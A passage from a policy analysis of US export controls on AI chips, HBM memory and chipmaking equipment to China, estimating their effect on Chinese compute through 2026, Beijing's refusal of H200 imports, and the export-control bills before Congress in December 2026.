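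The spending ratios give a rough idea of what China would have bought without the controls. The United States added about 26 million H100e in 2026. If a dollar had bought the same amount of compute in both countries, China would have added:

26 million ÷ 10 = 2.6 million H100e, at the 2025 ratio

26 million ÷ 5 = 5.2 million H100e, at the 2022–23 ratio

Other evidence gives similar figures. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make compute 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Without the controls, their 2026 spending would therefore have bought 2.7 million H100e (1.7 million × 1.6). McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. The same share of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e, although the earlier revenue also included chips for video games.

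The share due to export controls is probably above the bottom of this range, because Chinese companies seem to have had money they couldn't spend on the chips they wanted. The price of H200 servers in mainland China tripled in a year. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than $35 billion worth of Nvidia's permitted graphics cards, enough to pay for nearly 1.2 million H200s at $30,000 each.

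On these estimates, China would have received 8 to 16% of the world's new compute in 2026 without the export controls, instead of 5%. The United States added about 15 times as much compute as China. Lower Chinese spending accounts for a factor of 5 to 10 in that gap, and the controls and Beijing's response to them together account for a factor of 1.5 to 3.

### Controls on chips, memory and equipment

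Each of the three kinds of controls makes the others matter more, so their effects don't simply add up. If Chinese companies could buy any Nvidia chip, a shortage of Chinese memory would hardly affect them. If SMIC and CXMT could buy any machine, a ban on Nvidia chips would give them a captive market that they might eventually be able to supply.

The chip controls have the largest immediate effect, since Nvidia could deliver more chips within months if they were lifted. The memory controls mainly limit Huawei. Goujon and colleagues calculate that China will have enough logic dies for about 1.2 million Ascends in 2027 if yields are poor and AI chips get a quarter of its 7 nm capacity. With a 50% yield and half of the capacity, it would have enough for more than 6 million. At the Ascend 950's speed, that range is equivalent to 0.6 to 3 million H100e, compared with Huawei's 880,000 in 2026.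 Unlimited foreign memory might therefore add anywhere from almost nothing to about 2 million H100e a year.

The equipment controls work more slowly, because factories take years to build, but they are the hardest for China to get around. TSMC's capacity for processes more advanced than 7 nm is over 11 times the combined 7 nm capacity of SMIC and Huawei. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that China was about five years from a usable EUV machine of its own. The contacts thought the United States was more likely to let China use TSMC's factories than buy EUV machines.

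A lack of government support is a weaker explanation, at least for chipmaking. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry since 2014, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The main American programme, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, authorised about $52.7 billion. The lack of support described in AI 2027 may concern AI developers instead, but the Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek. In 2026 the Chinese government made the shortage worse mainly by keeping foreign chips out.

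### The case of the 3 million H200s

When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, McGuire calculated that sales of 3 million in 2026 would give China more compute than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000. That is almost three times as many as the largest data centre then held, and about nine times the compute at Huawei's Horinger site in August 2026.

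The comparison with Chinese production is well supported. Three million H200s equal 3 million H100e, while all Chinese designers together made about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Even McGuire's high forecast for Huawei in 2027, 4 million Ascend 950s, equals 2 million H100e. Epoch AI expects about 1 million H100e from Huawei in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese HBM, so Chinese production might not reach 3 million H100e until 2029 or 2030.

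But the 3 million was an assumption about sales, and neither government allowed nearly that many. US licences covered at most about a million chips, and only an estimated 30,000 to 100,000 had reached the mainland by late November. About 600,000 were stored in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission.

This is hard to reconcile with McGuire's claim that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips. If so, China should have welcomed the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing power. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells, but that would have meant giving up a lot, since the chips left in Hong Kong were worth more than half of everything that Chinese designers made that year.

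A more convincing explanation is that the government cares more about ending its dependence on American chips than about having more compute now. CSIS reports that the government urged companies not to buy them "unless absolutely necessary". Chinese companies seem to have disagreed. Anthropic quotes an executive at one large cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow self-sufficiency.

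Admitting the 600,000 H200s would have closed between a sixth and two-thirds of the gap between the compute China added in 2026 and what it might have added without the controls. The controls are still partly to blame for Beijing's refusal. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and in July promised to allow it again, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that any permission would last. But China preferred domestic chips before the controls began. It had set a target of making 70% of its own chips by 2025, and it reached about 30%.

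### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

Before 2022, the Chinese government spent years urging companies to buy domestic chips and equipment, with disappointing results, because foreign products were better. CSIS argues that the export controls succeeded in getting companies to buy Chinese products. A company that might lose its foreign supplier overnight has its own reason to try a Chinese one, and Chinese suppliers can invest more safely when they know they will have customers.

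Chinese toolmakers' share of China's equipment market has grown. CSIS puts it at 10 to 15% before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Goujon and colleagues put it at only about a quarter in 2026, but they describe the same trend. From the second quarter of 2024, the five leading Chinese toolmakers' sales grew by an average of 36% a year, while the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by 3% a year. At those rates, a 25% share would become about 32% in a year.

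These gains are weak evidence of progress on advanced AI chips. CSIS thinks they probably come mostly from equipment for older processes. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, sells almost everything a factory needs except lithography machines. The controls also did not cause all of the growth in Chinese chipmaking. CXMT's share of the world's DRAM capacity rose from 10% to over 16% in about two years, helped by a worldwide memory shortage that raised the price of ordinary DRAM.

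State buyers provide the most dependable demand for AI chips. The government reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Paul Triolo, one of the Asia Society analysts, expects the first users of Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and other state-owned companies.

Huawei would learn more from having China's best AI developers as users, because their engineers find faults in its chips and software by pushing them to their limits. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, has trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascends. But Triolo expects Moonshot to keep training its main models on Nvidia chips for as long as it can get them, and to start using Huawei's for running and fine-tuning models. Smuggling and renting therefore weaken the controls by giving China more compute and by sparing its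 best developers from having to improve Huawei's products. The November 2026 rule on renting may reduce both effects.

### More compute or fewer imports?

Most of the growth in the number of Chinese chips shipped has so far replaced imports. IDC's figures imply that suppliers other than Nvidia, most of them Chinese, shipped about 630,000 more AI chips in China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer. So about 85% of the increase only made up for Nvidia's decline.

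The effect on computing power depends on which Nvidia chip a Chinese one replaces. In early 2025, most of the chips Nvidia could legally sell to China were H20s. A Huawei Ascend has three to five times the H20's arithmetic speed, so replacing H20s with Ascends added compute. In 2026 the alternative was the H200, which is twice as fast as the Ascend 950.

Chinese designers supplied about 360,000 H100e more in 2026 than in 2025. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong amounted to 600,000 H100e, so China gave up more compute by keeping them out than it gained from a year's growth in its own production. Keeping them out probably didn't increase production in 2026, because Huawei already couldn't make enough chips for its Chinese customers. Its sales were limited by the supply of memory and working dies rather than by competition.

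Guaranteed demand could still raise production later by encouraging banks, investors and the government to pay for new factories. The argument about domestic industry is therefore more a forecast for the 2030s than an explanation of what happened by 2026. Even then, the comparison should be with what Huawei could have done without the controls. It would have kept its access to TSMC and might well be making faster chips in larger numbers.

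### Companies and governments with a stake

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and would benefit from a larger American lead. It calls the export controls "incredibly successful" and wants the US government to tighten them. It says there is little evidence that China's drive for self-sufficiency will threaten the American lead in chips, and points out that the largest state programmes began years before the controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the machines to make them.

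Nvidia wants to sell to China. Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive after a brief absence in November, warns that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). In April he said that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). He was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee in December, arguing that the world should build its AI on American technology but that America should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

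Huawei has lost its access to TSMC but gained a home market with much less foreign competition. According to Graylin and colleagues, it has privately accepted that it will stay on the US lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying to get off such lists, and delisting was the request the analysts heard most often from Chinese contacts. Chinese officials publicly attack the controls. In July 2026 Beijing called the bills then before Congress a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Anthropic suspects that officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy. That seems plausible, since a government has little reason to lobby against controls that don't work.

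Analysts without an obvious commercial interest mostly agree that the controls have reduced China's compute, but disagree about whether the reduction is worth the drawbacks. McGuire, a former US official, regards Huawei's weakness as proof that the controls work. Goujon and colleagues accept that the controls cap China's compute, but think Washington focuses too much on chips and too little on China's strengths in manufacturing and raw materials. CSIS thinks any advantage from the controls may be short-lived. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society concludes that "the policy is working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". He thinks Chinese companies have reorganised around the shortage, so further tightening would achieve less than the first controls did.

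### Why the answer depends on the date

The main limit on China's compute has changed several times since 2022:

| Period | Main limits on China's compute |
|---|---|
| 2022 to October 2023 | Spending |
| October 2023 to July 2025 | US rules that allowed only weakened chips, and from April 2025 not even the H20 |
| August 2025 to the end of 2026 | The US ban on Blackwells and Beijing's refusal of permitted chips |
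| From 2027 | Chinese production of HBM, and US rules on renting |

Over the longer term, there are two opposing trends. The first is that leading AI developers need more compute every year. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that China can match the largest American clusters for now by combining smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips. He expects this to stop working once training a single model takes millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. China already seems to be falling behind. The Horinger site has less than a tenth of the compute of the largest American site, and Huawei made about 1.3 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, fewer than the 1.9 million Harithas expected.

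The other trend is the growth of China's own chip factories. The AI Futures Project expects them to supply large numbers of chips in the early 2030s if the US enforces its export controls weakly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. It thinks a slight American lead in 2027 could shrink to almost nothing by 2030 with weak enforcement, while a strong lead could last until 2035 or beyond with strict enforcement. It thinks moving from weak to strict enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars, little more than the roughly $200 million annual budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

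The controls should therefore matter more each year while the world's compute grows much faster than Chinese production, and less once Chinese factories begin to catch up. They are unlikely to do so before about 2030. China probably won't have its own EUV machines before then, and even Epoch AI's generous forecast has Huawei making less compute in 2030 than Nvidia did in 2026. If AI becomes transformative in 2027, as in AI 2027, China has to compete while the controls are most effective, whereas by the mid-2030s it may have a large chip industry that the controls helped to create.

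### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was close to adding three export-control bills to its annual defence legislation. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last senior lawmaker whose approval they needed, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports. Each bill affects a different part of China's supply:

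| Bill | Main provisions | Chinese compute it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restricts remote access to chips abroad; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | About 1 million H100e of rented chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggled chips, about 480,000 H100e in 2025 |
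| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including those from allied countries | Future output of SMIC and CXMT |

The ban on Blackwells would change little at first, because BIS already refuses to license them for China. It would mainly stop the administration from changing its mind, as it did with the H20 and the H200. The rules on renting and tracking could reduce China's compute more in the short run. Tracking would not affect chips already in China, but it would make new ones harder to divert. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

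*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that the two companies had lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions. But Nvidia's influence had weakened by December. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of putting national security at risk to boost Nvidia's profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also blames the government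 for protecting loopholes that China exploits.

The MATCH Act could have the largest effect in the long run, because it concerns the factories that China would need in the 2030s. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators have softened the bill to require US permission instead, so much would depend on how many permits the US government grants. Goujon and colleagues expect machines without foreign servicing to deteriorate and eventually fail. They also warn that China could retaliate by restricting exports of tungsten, molybdenum and the magnets that foreign companies need to build chipmaking equipment.
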